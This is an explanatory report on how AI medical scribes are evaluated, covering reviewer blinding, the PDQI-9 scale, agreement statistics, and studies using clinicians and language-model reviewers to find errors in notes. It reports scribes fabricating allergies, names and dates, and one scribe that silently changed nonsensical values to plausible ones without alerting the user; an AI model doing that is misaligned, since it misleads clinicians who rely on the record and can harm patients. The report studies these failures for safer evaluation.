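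If the panel compares software with people, reviewers should not know which of them wrote each note. In *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, a study of doctors' dictated notes, the researchers shuffled the notes from both groups and removed formatting that might reveal the method. Palm and colleagues labelled the two notes for each visit "Model 1" and "Model 2", and one of their figure legends lists the scribe as Model 1. If reviewers saw the same labels at every visit, anyone who recognised the software's style once would have known the source of every later note. Organisers can avoid this by assigning the labels separately for each visit. They can also ask reviewers at the end to guess who wrote each note. If the guesses are mostly right, the blinding failed.

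Reviewers are trained before the real ratings begin. In the study by Palm and colleagues, one of the two cardiology reviewers was a "hard grader" who consistently gave lower scores than the others. This had little effect on the comparison between scribe and physician, because the same reviewer scored both, but it meant that cardiology scores could not be compared with those from other specialties. Palm and colleagues suggest training the reviewers or adjusting their scores statistically.

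The reviewers might each rate the same ten notes independently, compare results, rewrite any criterion they read differently, and try ten more. They have to settle questions such as whether "no chest pain" counts as a fabrication when nobody mentioned chest pain but the patient plainly had none. Fox and colleagues found that AI reviewers' counts changed several-fold depending on whether the instruction was strict or lenient, so the wording matters.

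At least two reviewers then rate each note independently. If money is short, only part of the sample can get a second rating. In the dictation study, three physicians rated 100 notes each. Half of the 200 notes got two ratings and the other half got one, which was still enough to measure agreement. Rotating the pairs helps, because if the same two reviewers always work together, the analyst can't easily tell whether low ratings come from harsh reviewers or bad notes.

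Reviewers will disagree, so before the ratings come in, the organisers need to write down how they will settle disputes. They could count an error if either reviewer reports it, count it only if both do, or send it to a third reviewer who hears the recording and doesn't know which reviewer gave which rating. A third reviewer is usually better than a discussion, in which the junior doctor may give way. The choice of rule can change the result several times over. If two reviewers both fail 2 notes out of 100 and disagree about another 8, the rate of unsafe notes is 2% when both must fail a note and 10% when either one is enough.

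The organisers should publish how much the reviewers agreed before anyone settled their disputes. Once each note has a single verdict, readers can't see how much of the result depended on the tie-breaker.

### PDQI-9, item by item

Many panels rate notes with PDQI-9, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument. A reviewer scores the note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on each of nine qualities, for a total between 9 and 45.

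| Item | The ideal note | What complicates it for a scribe's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | Contains the latest test results and recommendations | Software that only hears the visit may have no access to them |
| Accurate | Is true and free of incorrect information | One rating covers a misspelt name and a wrong dose |
| Thorough | Covers every issue that matters to the patient | A reviewer without the recording can't see what is missing |
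| Useful | Is highly relevant, with valuable information or analysis | Reviewers differ on what counts as relevant |
| Organized | Has a structure that helps the reader follow the patient's course | Neat layout is easy for software, whatever the content |
| Comprehensible | Is clear and unambiguous | A false sentence can be perfectly clear |
| Succinct | Is brief and doesn't repeat itself | A more thorough note is usually a longer one |
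| Synthesized | Reflects an understanding of the patient and an ability to plan care | The software has only the reasoning that the doctor spoke aloud |
| Internally consistent | Has no part that contradicts or ignores another | A wrong dose repeated throughout is consistent |

The evidence behind the scale is thin. In *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (accepted in 2012), two groups of physicians, 7 programme directors and 24 senior doctors, rated three sets of hospital notes, each with an admission note, a progress note and a discharge summary. Agreement was good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that scores varied only because the notes did. But the test covered only nine notes, all from inpatients, and the paper recommends trials at other institutions and in other specialties.

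Researchers have since altered the scale to suit AI text. According to *Democratizing cost-effective, agentic artificial intelligence to multilingual medical summarization through knowledge distillation*, Tierney and colleagues made the ten-item version now in wide use, which omits "up to date" and adds "free from hallucination" and "free from bias", for a maximum of 50. For its own Arabic summaries, the paper adds three items on grammar, specialist language and cultural competence. Palm and colleagues also dropped "up to date", added items on fairness and on fit with the specialty, and asked a separate yes-or-no question about hallucinations. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System* dropped both "up to date" and "synthesized" because its student raters couldn't judge them.

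PDSQI-9 is a separate instrument for evaluating summaries that a language model writes from a patient's existing records. It keeps most of the PDQI-9 items but replaces "up to date" and "internally consistent" with items on whether the summary cites its sources and whether it uses stigmatizing language. Those changes suit a chart summary, where a reader needs to trace each claim to one of perhaps fifty older notes. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* applied PDSQI-9 to 200 such summaries from several specialties.

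Studies that report a "PDQI-9" score may rate different sets of qualities, with a maximum of 35, 40, 45 or 50, so a 36 in one study may not be comparable to a 36 in another.

### When reviewers disagree about the same note

The most worrying result for PDQI-9 predates AI scribes. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, tested the scale on 220 emergency department notes, half of them made with the help of a human scribe. The scores did not distinguish good notes from poor ones. Fox and colleagues, citing the study, report a correlation of 0.07 between the two reviewers' scores, which means that one reviewer's score predicts less than 1% of the variation in the other's.

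The gap between 0.83 and 0.07 could be partly due to the notes. Reviewers agree more easily when some notes are excellent and others are very poor than when all are competent, and the 2012 test included a comparison of the best note with the worst. A hospital evaluating a scribe will mostly see competent notes, so its situation is probably closer to that of the emergency department study. Each panel therefore has to measure its own agreement and can't rely on the 2012 figure.

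Wang and colleagues also had trouble getting reviewers to agree. They recorded 40 visits in which clinicians counselled pregnant women about quitting smoking, and built their own scribe from publicly available models to write the notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Duke proposes evaluation framework for AI scribes as VC dollars pour in* reports that the two human reviewers agreed on note quality 53% of the time, which the researchers attributed to the complexity of the cases. According to Fox and colleagues, agreement changed when the researchers merged the five-point ratings into three points.

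A shorter scale can change agreement even if the reviewers' opinions stay the same. If one reviewer gives a note 4 and the other gives it 5, they disagree on a five-point scale but agree on a three-point scale that merges the top two grades. The 53% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the reviewers used each grade. Two reviewers choosing at random from all five grades would match 20% of the time, but two choosing at random between only 4 and 5 would match 50% of the time.

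High agreement figures need the same caution, because reviewers could reach them without reading the notes. Palm and colleagues measured agreement with an index called rWG, which is 1 − S²/σ², and counted anything above 0.7 as high. S² is the variance of the scores that one note received, and σ² is the variance that random scoring across the whole scale would produce, which is 2 on a five-point scale. Suppose two reviewers each toss a coin to decide whether a note gets 4 or 5. Half the time they match, and the index is 1. The other half they differ by a point, so S² is 0.5 and the index is 0.75. The average is about 0.88, which is above the 0.7 threshold.

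Palm and colleagues reported average values between 0.68 (cardiology) and 0.88 (orthopedics), which rule out extreme disagreement but don't establish whether the reviewers agreed about which notes were better.

### Cohen's kappa, and why rare errors break it

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of notes on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own pass rate but chose which notes to pass at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

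Suppose two reviewers pass or fail 100 notes, and a fail means that the note contains a clinically significant error.

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A passes** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **Reviewer A fails** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 92 of the 100 notes, so observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.92. Each passes 94% of notes and fails 6%, so by chance both would pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% and both would fail 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. Chance agreement, pₑ, is therefore 0.8872, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. Many readers would call that poor, despite the 92% agreement.

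Kappa is low because unsafe notes are rare. Two reviewers who pass nearly everything would agree on about 89 of the 100 notes by chance, and these two agreed on only about 3 of the remaining 11. If half the notes had been unsafe, with both reviewers passing 46, both failing 46 and disagreeing on the same 8, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84.

Some statisticians respond with measures that depend less on how rare the failures are, but these can be too flattering.

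| Measure, for the same 100 notes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92 ÷ 100 | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ 0.1128 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently | (0.92 − 0.1128) ÷ 0.8872 | 0.91 |
| Agreement on passes | 2 × 90 ÷ (94 + 94) | 96% |
| Agreement on failures | 2 × 2 ÷ (6 + 6) | 33% |

The last row matters most for a safety review. When one reviewer failed a note, the other failed it only a third of the time. Gwet's AC1 of 0.91 is correct, but it mostly reflects the 90 notes that both reviewers passed. A report should print the full two-by-two table, so readers can calculate the other statistics, and state the agreement on failures beside any summary index.

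The same table also gives a rough estimate of how many unsafe notes both reviewers missed. Reviewer B caught 2 of the 6 notes that A failed. If every failure was justified and the reviewers' misses were unrelated, this suggests that B catches about a third of unsafe notes. B failed 6 notes, so there would be about 18 unsafe notes, of which the two reviewers found 10 and missed about 8. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two notes that both reviewers failed. Some of the failures may be false alarms, which would lower it, and both reviewers probably overlook the same subtle errors, which would raise it.

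Organisers can measure how well reviewers detect unsafe notes by planting a clinically significant error in some of them. If a reviewer finds 21 of 30 planted errors, their detection rate is about 70%. Planting errors also makes failures common enough for kappa to be a reliable measure of agreement. Organisers must exclude the planted notes when calculating the scribe's error rate, and invented errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

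### One dangerous error in a good note

A note that would hurt a patient can still get a high total score. Suppose a draft gives ten times the right dose of a blood thinner and is otherwise excellent. On the ten-item version, it might get 2 for accuracy and 5 on each of the other nine items, for a total of 47 out of 50. A plain, correct note with 4 on every item gets 40.

Total scores have also hidden differences in real evaluations. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reported a higher total for the scribe's notes than for the clinicians' notes, 37.06 against 34.6 out of 40, although the scribe's notes were slightly less accurate. Five of the seven products that Draper and colleagues tested had median scores of at least 45.5 out of 50, which left little room on the scale to separate them, but the error counts showed many differences.

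Even Taylor and colleagues' safety score had this weakness. They gave each note up to one point for each of four error types and took off 0.2 points per grade of severity, so a perfect note scored 4 and a note whose only error was grade 5 scored 3. Nineteen notes contained an error of grade 4 or 5, but only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight notes with a potentially serious error scored 3 or higher.

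Researchers at Suki have made the fullest case against whole-note scores. Suki sells an AI scribe and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*, is exploring its own rating method, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Its researchers had physicians use PDQI-9 to rate 84 pairs of notes, written by two candidate models, in internal medicine, oncology, pediatrics and orthopedic surgery. Suki's *The broken ruler* (2026) reports that two reviewers of the same note agreed no more often than a coin flip would produce, and that they did not agree at all on fabricated or incorrect facts. Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* adds that the reviewers' consistency varied with the model that wrote the note, and that a data-formatting bug at first hid the worst disagreement.

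Suki's researchers want reviewers to check notes sentence by sentence for specific errors, with published figures on reviewer agreement and a statistical test before each new model is released. In Fierce Healthcare, the chief medical officer gives the example of a patient with a history of tuberculosis. "Latent" tuberculosis means the infection is still in the body, while previously treated tuberculosis has resolved. The two phrases look almost equally plausible in a tidy note, but they can lead to different treatment.

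The finding about fabrications is less damning than it sounds, because kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most notes. Suppose two reviewers rate 20 notes and each reports one fabrication, in different notes. They agree on 18 of the 20, yet kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A sample of about 20 pairs per specialty can easily produce such a result. It would still be a safety problem, because neither reviewer confirmed the other's finding, but it would not mean that they rated notes at random.

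Suki's staff had also judged PDQI-9 more favorably ten months before the company criticized it. In October 2025, Palm and colleagues called it a validated and practical framework and reported agreement of 0.94 on the hallucination question. The notes, models and reviewers differed between the two evaluations, and the choice of agreement measure may explain some of the contrast.

A common scale can capture problems that an error count would miss, such as a long, repetitive note that takes the next doctor longer to read and may bury the one important finding. Palm and colleagues chose PDQI-9 over another instrument, Q-Note, because it doesn't require particular sections and so works across specialties. Hospitals also need to ask the same questions if they want to compare results, and Kerimoğlu and colleagues found that researchers evaluating scribes have not settled on any established framework.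 The variety of PDQI-9 versions weakens the case for a common scale, but researchers could fix that by agreeing on one.

Checking sentence by sentence doesn't solve the problem of measuring agreement either. Fabrications are rarer per sentence than per note, so kappa is likely to be even less reliable. The advantage is that when two reviewers disagree about a particular sentence, a third can settle it by checking the recording.

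Reviewers should rate organization and length on the shared scale and separately record every error with its type and severity, without combining the two into one score. One clinically significant error should fail the note, however well it reads. The total out of 50 is the least useful number and could be left out. It is unreliable even as a summary of reviewers' preferences. In the study by Palm and colleagues, reviewers gave physicians' notes a slightly higher average score (4.25 against 4.20 out of 5) but preferred the scribe's notes when asked directly (47% against 39%).

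### Eleven scribes against eighteen clinicians

The largest comparison to date of AI scribes and clinicians documenting the same visits comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published it in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. Actors trained to play patients recorded five primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers.

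Thirty raters scored the notes on the ten-item version of PDQI-9 without knowing the source of each note. Federal Practitioner reports that six raters scored each case and three people wrote notes for it, which accounts for 15 of the 18 clinicians.

Human notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes in all five cases. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* reports the average scores out of 50.

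| Visit | Recording | Clinicians | AI scribes | Gap | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 | Yes |
| Chest pain | Both speakers in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 | Yes |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | No added difficulty reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 | No |
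| New patient | Both speakers with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 | No |

The noisy visit accounts for more than half of the total gap. Clinicians lead by about 8.6 points on average with it and about 5 without it. A score of 20.3 is very low, because a note rated 1 on every item would still get 10. But only one case had noise, so the design can't separate the effect of noise from anything else about that visit. The small gaps in the accented visits don't prove that scribes handle accents well, because the actors had only a few accents and six raters per case could easily miss a modest difference.

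Scribes scored lower than physicians on all ten items. HealthDay (2026) lists the widest gaps, on a five-point scale, as thoroughness (1.23 points), organization (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a reposted news report, gives gaps of 0.9 for freedom from hallucination and 0.7 for freedom from bias. The organization gap is surprising because reviewers in the study by Palm and colleagues rated the scribe's notes better organized than the physicians'. But that study tested one product and excluded recordings with very poor audio, and a scribe that catches only half of a noisy conversation will probably produce a badly organized note.

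Several features of the study favoured the clinicians. They worked from recordings and, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, without the pressures of a real clinic. The raters also judged the AI scribes' raw drafts, which a doctor would edit in practice. But the clinicians were not professional note-takers, who might have done even better. Reddy and colleagues conclude that clinicians should treat a scribe's output as a draft that needs review.

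The results also can't help a hospital choose a product. The researchers' contract kept them from interpreting results for individual vendors, so the averages may combine a few very bad products with several good ones. In an editorial, Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group, a large California physician group, asked for studies of real visits, for patients' views and for a clear statement of how much each quality matters. The last request addresses the main gap between this study and a safety review, which is that ten equally weighted items show that the scribes' notes were worse, but not how many could have hurt a patient.

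### What a clean result proves

Suppose a panel reviews 300 notes and finds no clinically significant error. The true rate could still be close to 1%.

If a fraction p of all notes contain such an error, the chance that 300 randomly chosen notes are all clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A scribe with a 1% error rate would therefore pass this audit about 4.9% of the time, just under the usual 5% cut-off for 95% confidence. More generally, after n clean notes, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

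A health system that produces 100,000 notes a year could then have up to 1,000 drafts a year with a clinically significant error, or about four every working day, even though its audit found none. That is an upper limit, and the real number might be zero. Tighter limits quickly require much more reviewer time. The last column assumes that two reviewers each spend ten minutes on a note.

| Notes reviewed, all clean | Upper bound on the error rate | Possible unsafe drafts per 100,000 | Reviewer hours |
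|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5,000 | 20 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 10,000 |

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the bound after 300 clean notes doubles to 2%, so the reviewers' detection rate on planted errors should be reported with the bound. The rule also assumes a random sample. Notes from five enthusiastic volunteers provide much less information about the other 200 doctors than the same number of randomly sampled notes would. The bound applies to the health system as a whole. If the 300 notes came from ten specialties, 30 from each, a clean result for any one specialty is consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%.

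The same arithmetic applies to any perfect score. An outside clinician checked 12 of the errors that Fox and colleagues had reported and agreed with all 12, but their confidence interval for the share of correct findings extends down to 75.8%.

Evaluators can stage rare situations, since no sample of practical size will contain enough of them. According to Fierce Healthcare, Wang and colleagues fed nonsensical information to their scribe in simulated cases. The scribe wrote the information into the note without any warning in 60% of cases and flagged the problem in 4%. In some others, it changed the value to something plausible without alerting the user. Staged tests like these measure how a scribe behaves when something odd happens, but not how often that will happen.

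### How far a panel's verdict reaches

Review panels are better at comparing scribes than at measuring absolute error rates, because when the same reviewers rate two products, or two versions of one product, their strictness affects both in much the same way. A hospital can learn quite reliably that one scribe makes twice as many medication errors as another, even if the reviewers would never agree on the exact rate for either. A comparison isn't enough to call a scribe "safe." The hospital has to state the largest error rate it would accept, and review enough notes, with a good enough detection rate, to rule out anything higher.

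Most panels have also rated drafts, not signed notes. Taylor Anderson, who led the five-scribe study in the previous section, told Federal Practitioner that no research covers the notes after editing, but Kerimoğlu and colleagues found three evaluations that included edited drafts, and students in *Impact of a Digital Scribe System* edited summaries that other students then rated. Students working from a recording are a poor substitute for a doctor editing between appointments, though. A panel could rate both the draft and the signed note from the same real visits, mixed together and unlabelled. If it found 20 clinically significant errors in the drafts and 14 of them remained in the signed notes, the clinicians' review had removed 30%.

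A panel's verdict applies to the software as it was on the day of the recording. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three commercial products they tested, so they could only date their notes. A hospital in the same position won't know when its vendor has replaced the model that the panel approved, so it has to repeat at least a small review on a fixed schedule. Sixty clean notes every three months would keep each quarter's upper bound at about 5%.

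## Using AI models as reviewers, and how the standard changes the count

Physicians can't read every note that a widely used scribe produces. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) covers one scribe in one European health system. A physician who spent ten minutes on each of the 236,153 notes would need about 39,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Usage logs don't show which notes need checking. The logs recorded no editing time for 138,196 notes, and Sanmark and colleagues point out that clinicians may have used these unchanged, edited them later in the record system or thrown them away.

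Health systems and vendors therefore turn to AI reviewers, language models that read the transcript and note and report errors. Researchers often call them LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of their medical uses, argues that clinical AI needs continuous monitoring and that this requires automated evaluation. But it also lists insufficient human validation among the risks.

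Older automatic scores cost even less to run. ROUGE and BLEU, the most common, count the words and phrases that a draft shares with a reference note. In *Measuring the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, Dahlberg, Käenniemi and colleagues (2026) found that such scores dominated the 37 studies they reviewed. They then tested several evaluation methods on synthetic notes they had deliberately altered. The word-overlap scores dropped for deletions and changed facts, but also for harmless paraphrases.

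Suppose the reference reads "No known drug allergies". The draft "Known drug allergies" shares three of the four words and scores 0.86 on the single-word version of ROUGE, where 1 is a perfect match. The draft "Patient denies any allergies to medication" scores 0.20, although it is the correct one.

AI reviewers and measures that compare meaning penalized paraphrases less and still responded to important changes, but their performance varied by model and language. Dahlberg and colleagues recommend using both, with people judging selected cases.

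### How an AI reviewer checks a note

A thorough AI review checks both accuracy and completeness, as the doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues did by hand. To check accuracy, the model splits the note into single claims and searches the transcript for support for each one. To check completeness, it lists the relevant facts in the transcript, ideally before it is given the note, and then searches the note for each fact.

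Suppose a draft note reads, "Started amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day for a chest infection." The accuracy check splits this into four claims (the drug, the dose, the frequency and the reason) and finds all four in the transcript, so the note gets a perfect score for accuracy. But the note is dangerous because it omits the patient's statement that penicillin once gave her a rash, and amoxicillin is a penicillin. The completeness check reports this omission.

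An AI reviewer also needs to see the clinical evidence. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the work of AI agents that use medical records and had six models review 416 faulty runs. When the reviewers saw only an agent's final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs. They were more reliable when they had access to the clinical evidence. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, was the only one to miss potentially dangerous overdoses, so a medical model is not automatically the safer choice. The study tested reviews of agents' actions, not visit notes, but a reviewer who sees a note without its transcript has the same problem.

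### Three scribes on the same 142 consultations

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues used AI reviewers to audit three commercial scribes on 142 consultations: 57 recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated US visits and 40 consultations that the team wrote. One product wrote two notes per consultation, and the three products wrote 565 notes in total.

Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, checked every note 12 times, once for each of 11 kinds of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately compared each of these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This left 618 candidates, about one in ten of the 5,898. The model calls cost about $530, less than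 a dollar a note.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one surviving error. This share is more informative than the total of 618 findings, because several passes often reported the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. They sorted most of the findings into 17 groups, the largest of which are listed below.

| Type of failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
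|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medication missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | The doctor allowed up to two paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | An inaudible name became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, and the note kept only the advice |
| Vague time turned into a date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
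| Patient's account recorded as an examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone call produced physical findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing that still needed booking appeared as performed |

In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. This error could have been fatal, because a doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The missing diagnoses all came from one product, in both of its note formats, so they probably result from its design.

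Some of these errors would be rarer in a clinic. Fox and colleagues gave the scribes no patient record, and a scribe connected to one would usually have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. This is not an estimate for connected scribes, because a record might not prevent every error of these two kinds and might cause new ones.

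The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the recordings with actors and below 20% for the consultations the team wrote. Without the team's consultations, the overall rate would be 36.8%. The three products' rates ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but the product with the lowest rate received written transcripts while the other two received audio, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

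### What the clinicians' checks establish

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing what the AI panel had decided. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. Both samples are small, and even the larger one has a confidence interval that extends down to 77.3%.

The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The panel may have been so strict that it rejected real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low. Or clinicians may tend to accept any error they are shown, in which case the 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 results are weak evidence. The clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, so the design can't separate these explanations. A future check could include some made-up errors, such as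 a "missing" allergy that the note plainly contains, to test whether clinicians are checking the items.

The clinicians never judged the same item, so their agreement with each other is also unknown.

### One changed instruction, eight times as many errors

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the review instruction affects an error rate. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had the same model, Claude Opus 5, review them again with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction.

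The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if it was a paraphrase, a justified clinical inference or clinically immaterial, or if the model was uncertain. The lenient instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, including minor and arguable points.

| Review standard | Candidates kept, of 1,295 | Notes with at least one error, of 115 |
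|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreak, strict instruction | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

For the same scribes and the same visits, reviewers found errors in 28% of notes under the strict instruction and 97% under the lenient one. Each sampled note had about 11 candidate errors, so a reviewer that keeps four in five will find something in nearly every note. The lenient review kept all 134 errors that the strict panel had kept and added 889 more, so the two instructions set different thresholds on much the same scale.

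Adding a second model and a tiebreak changed the share of candidates by only one percentage point. The choice of model mattered more. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5, so a team that used only GPT-5.5 might have reported errors in more than half of all notes.

The instruction also changes which errors seem most common. The strict review kept 4.3% of the candidates about misplaced text, and the lenient review kept 88.5%. Across the whole audit, the strict panel kept 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions. Deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes more judgement than checking a statement against the transcript, and the strict panel was told to reject doubtful cases. This may largely explain why omissions were less than a quarter of the errors here but a majority in most of the human audits.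 GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

The instruction also affected comparisons between products. The share of candidates kept differed 4.5-fold between products under the strict instruction but only 1.2-fold under the lenient one, and two products swapped ranks. A buyer comparing scribes should check whether the ranking is the same under strict and lenient review.

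The right rate depends on how it will be used. A strict review suits a public claim that a product makes dangerous errors, because few of its findings are open to dispute. The errors found by a lenient review are closer to those a careful clinician would want to fix before signing the note.

Fox and colleagues report that research teams at two vendors tested their own products and also found that the count depends on the standard. Vachhani and colleagues reduced the flagged rate on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported. For example, if a patient mentions taking metformin and the note says "type 2 diabetes", one reviewer might record a fabrication and another a reasonable inference.

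Counts by human auditors also depend on the standard, and the headline figure may not show what that standard was. Oleson (2024), in *DeepScore*, reported that the scribe made by DeepScribe, his employer, captured 90.2% of key facts. Only omissions of major or critical impact counted against it. Leaving out a detail about the patient's main symptom would not lower the score, because the company's own scale rates that omission as a moderate risk of harm.

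Fox and colleagues' audit also involved no real patients and only English consultations. It had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether scribes do worse than doctors. It also misses errors that the first model never proposed, and any among the 7,780 candidates that the model set aside as unimportant. The researchers work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and a finding that error rates need careful evaluation suits its business. But they used none of the company's products to produce these rates, and they released their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the audit.

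### What AI reviewers miss when something is absent

The same team, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), studied omissions in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They first looked for reliable notes to use as an answer key. They used AI models to audit 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public datasets, and the models found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. This is also a reason to be cautious about word-overlap scores, which treat such notes as correct.

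The team therefore repaired the notes and built 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. In 298 copies they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered one. They then measured how often an AI reviewer scored the flawed copy lower than the complete note, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Eight ordinary reviewer designs achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

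A model can compare an invented sentence with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to check, and the question "Is anything missing?" doesn't give the model anything specific to look for. Rewording the question, taking eight votes instead of one and using software to rewrite the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector of omissions. The models either flagged few notes at all or flagged many complete notes along with the incomplete ones.

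Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One method used separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and check the note for them. The other combined listing and checking in a single prompt and gave the model room to reason before answering.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
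|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary design that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best ordinary design that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Facts listed and checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Facts listed and checked in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt cost about 5 cents a note and detected 58.9% of the omissions that the team graded critical, but it returned only a score. The separate steps cost about 45 cents a note and detected 39.7% of those omissions, but they named the missing fact, so a clinician could go straight to it.

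The way the reviewer combines its findings also affects how many omissions it catches. With about 38 facts to check, one missing fact lowers the share present by less than three percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. On the team's held-out notes, flagging notes whose share fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of those with an omission. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

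Most omissions still go undetected. If 150 of 1,000 drafts contained an omission, the single prompt would flag about 55 of those 150 at the rates in the table and miss about 95. It would also flag 53 complete notes, so about half its flags would be false alarms.

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its main place but appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such omissions, the separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught 4. If an allergy is missing from the allergy list but mentioned in the plan, a doctor who reads only the list will miss it.

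The methods also need adjusting for real products. On 261 notes from the three commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission and 44.2% of the notes that the strict panel had cleared. Some of the cleared notes it flagged probably do contain omissions that the panel was too strict to count. After the team reset the threshold, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the cleared notes.

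The team built its test by listing facts from transcripts, and the winning methods work the same way, so the test may favor them. Fox and colleagues respond that a different fact-listing method, with its own prompts, ranked the pairs about equally well. They also had a physician judge ten notes on which the separate-steps method and the best ordinary design disagreed. The physician agreed with the separate-steps method every time, but was also an author. Nobody outside the team has labelled the omissions yet.

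A hospital that adopts the separate-steps method also has to keep an accuracy check running. The method scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, because an invented sentence doesn't reduce the number of true facts in the note.

### How often AI and physician reviewers agree

AI reviewers agree with clinicians most often when checking a statement already in the text. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studied how unsupported diagnoses in AI-written notes spread into later AI summaries. A clinician who did not know the AI evaluator's verdicts agreed with it on 22 of 24 pairs of summaries. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement.

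Results are worse when reviewers have to find the errors themselves. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician and two AI models reviewed 60 items from a dataset for training medical AI. The clinician found six factual errors, and each model found three of them. Kappa was 0.23 for one model and 0.29 for the other. The items were not visit notes, and six errors are too few for a reliable rate.

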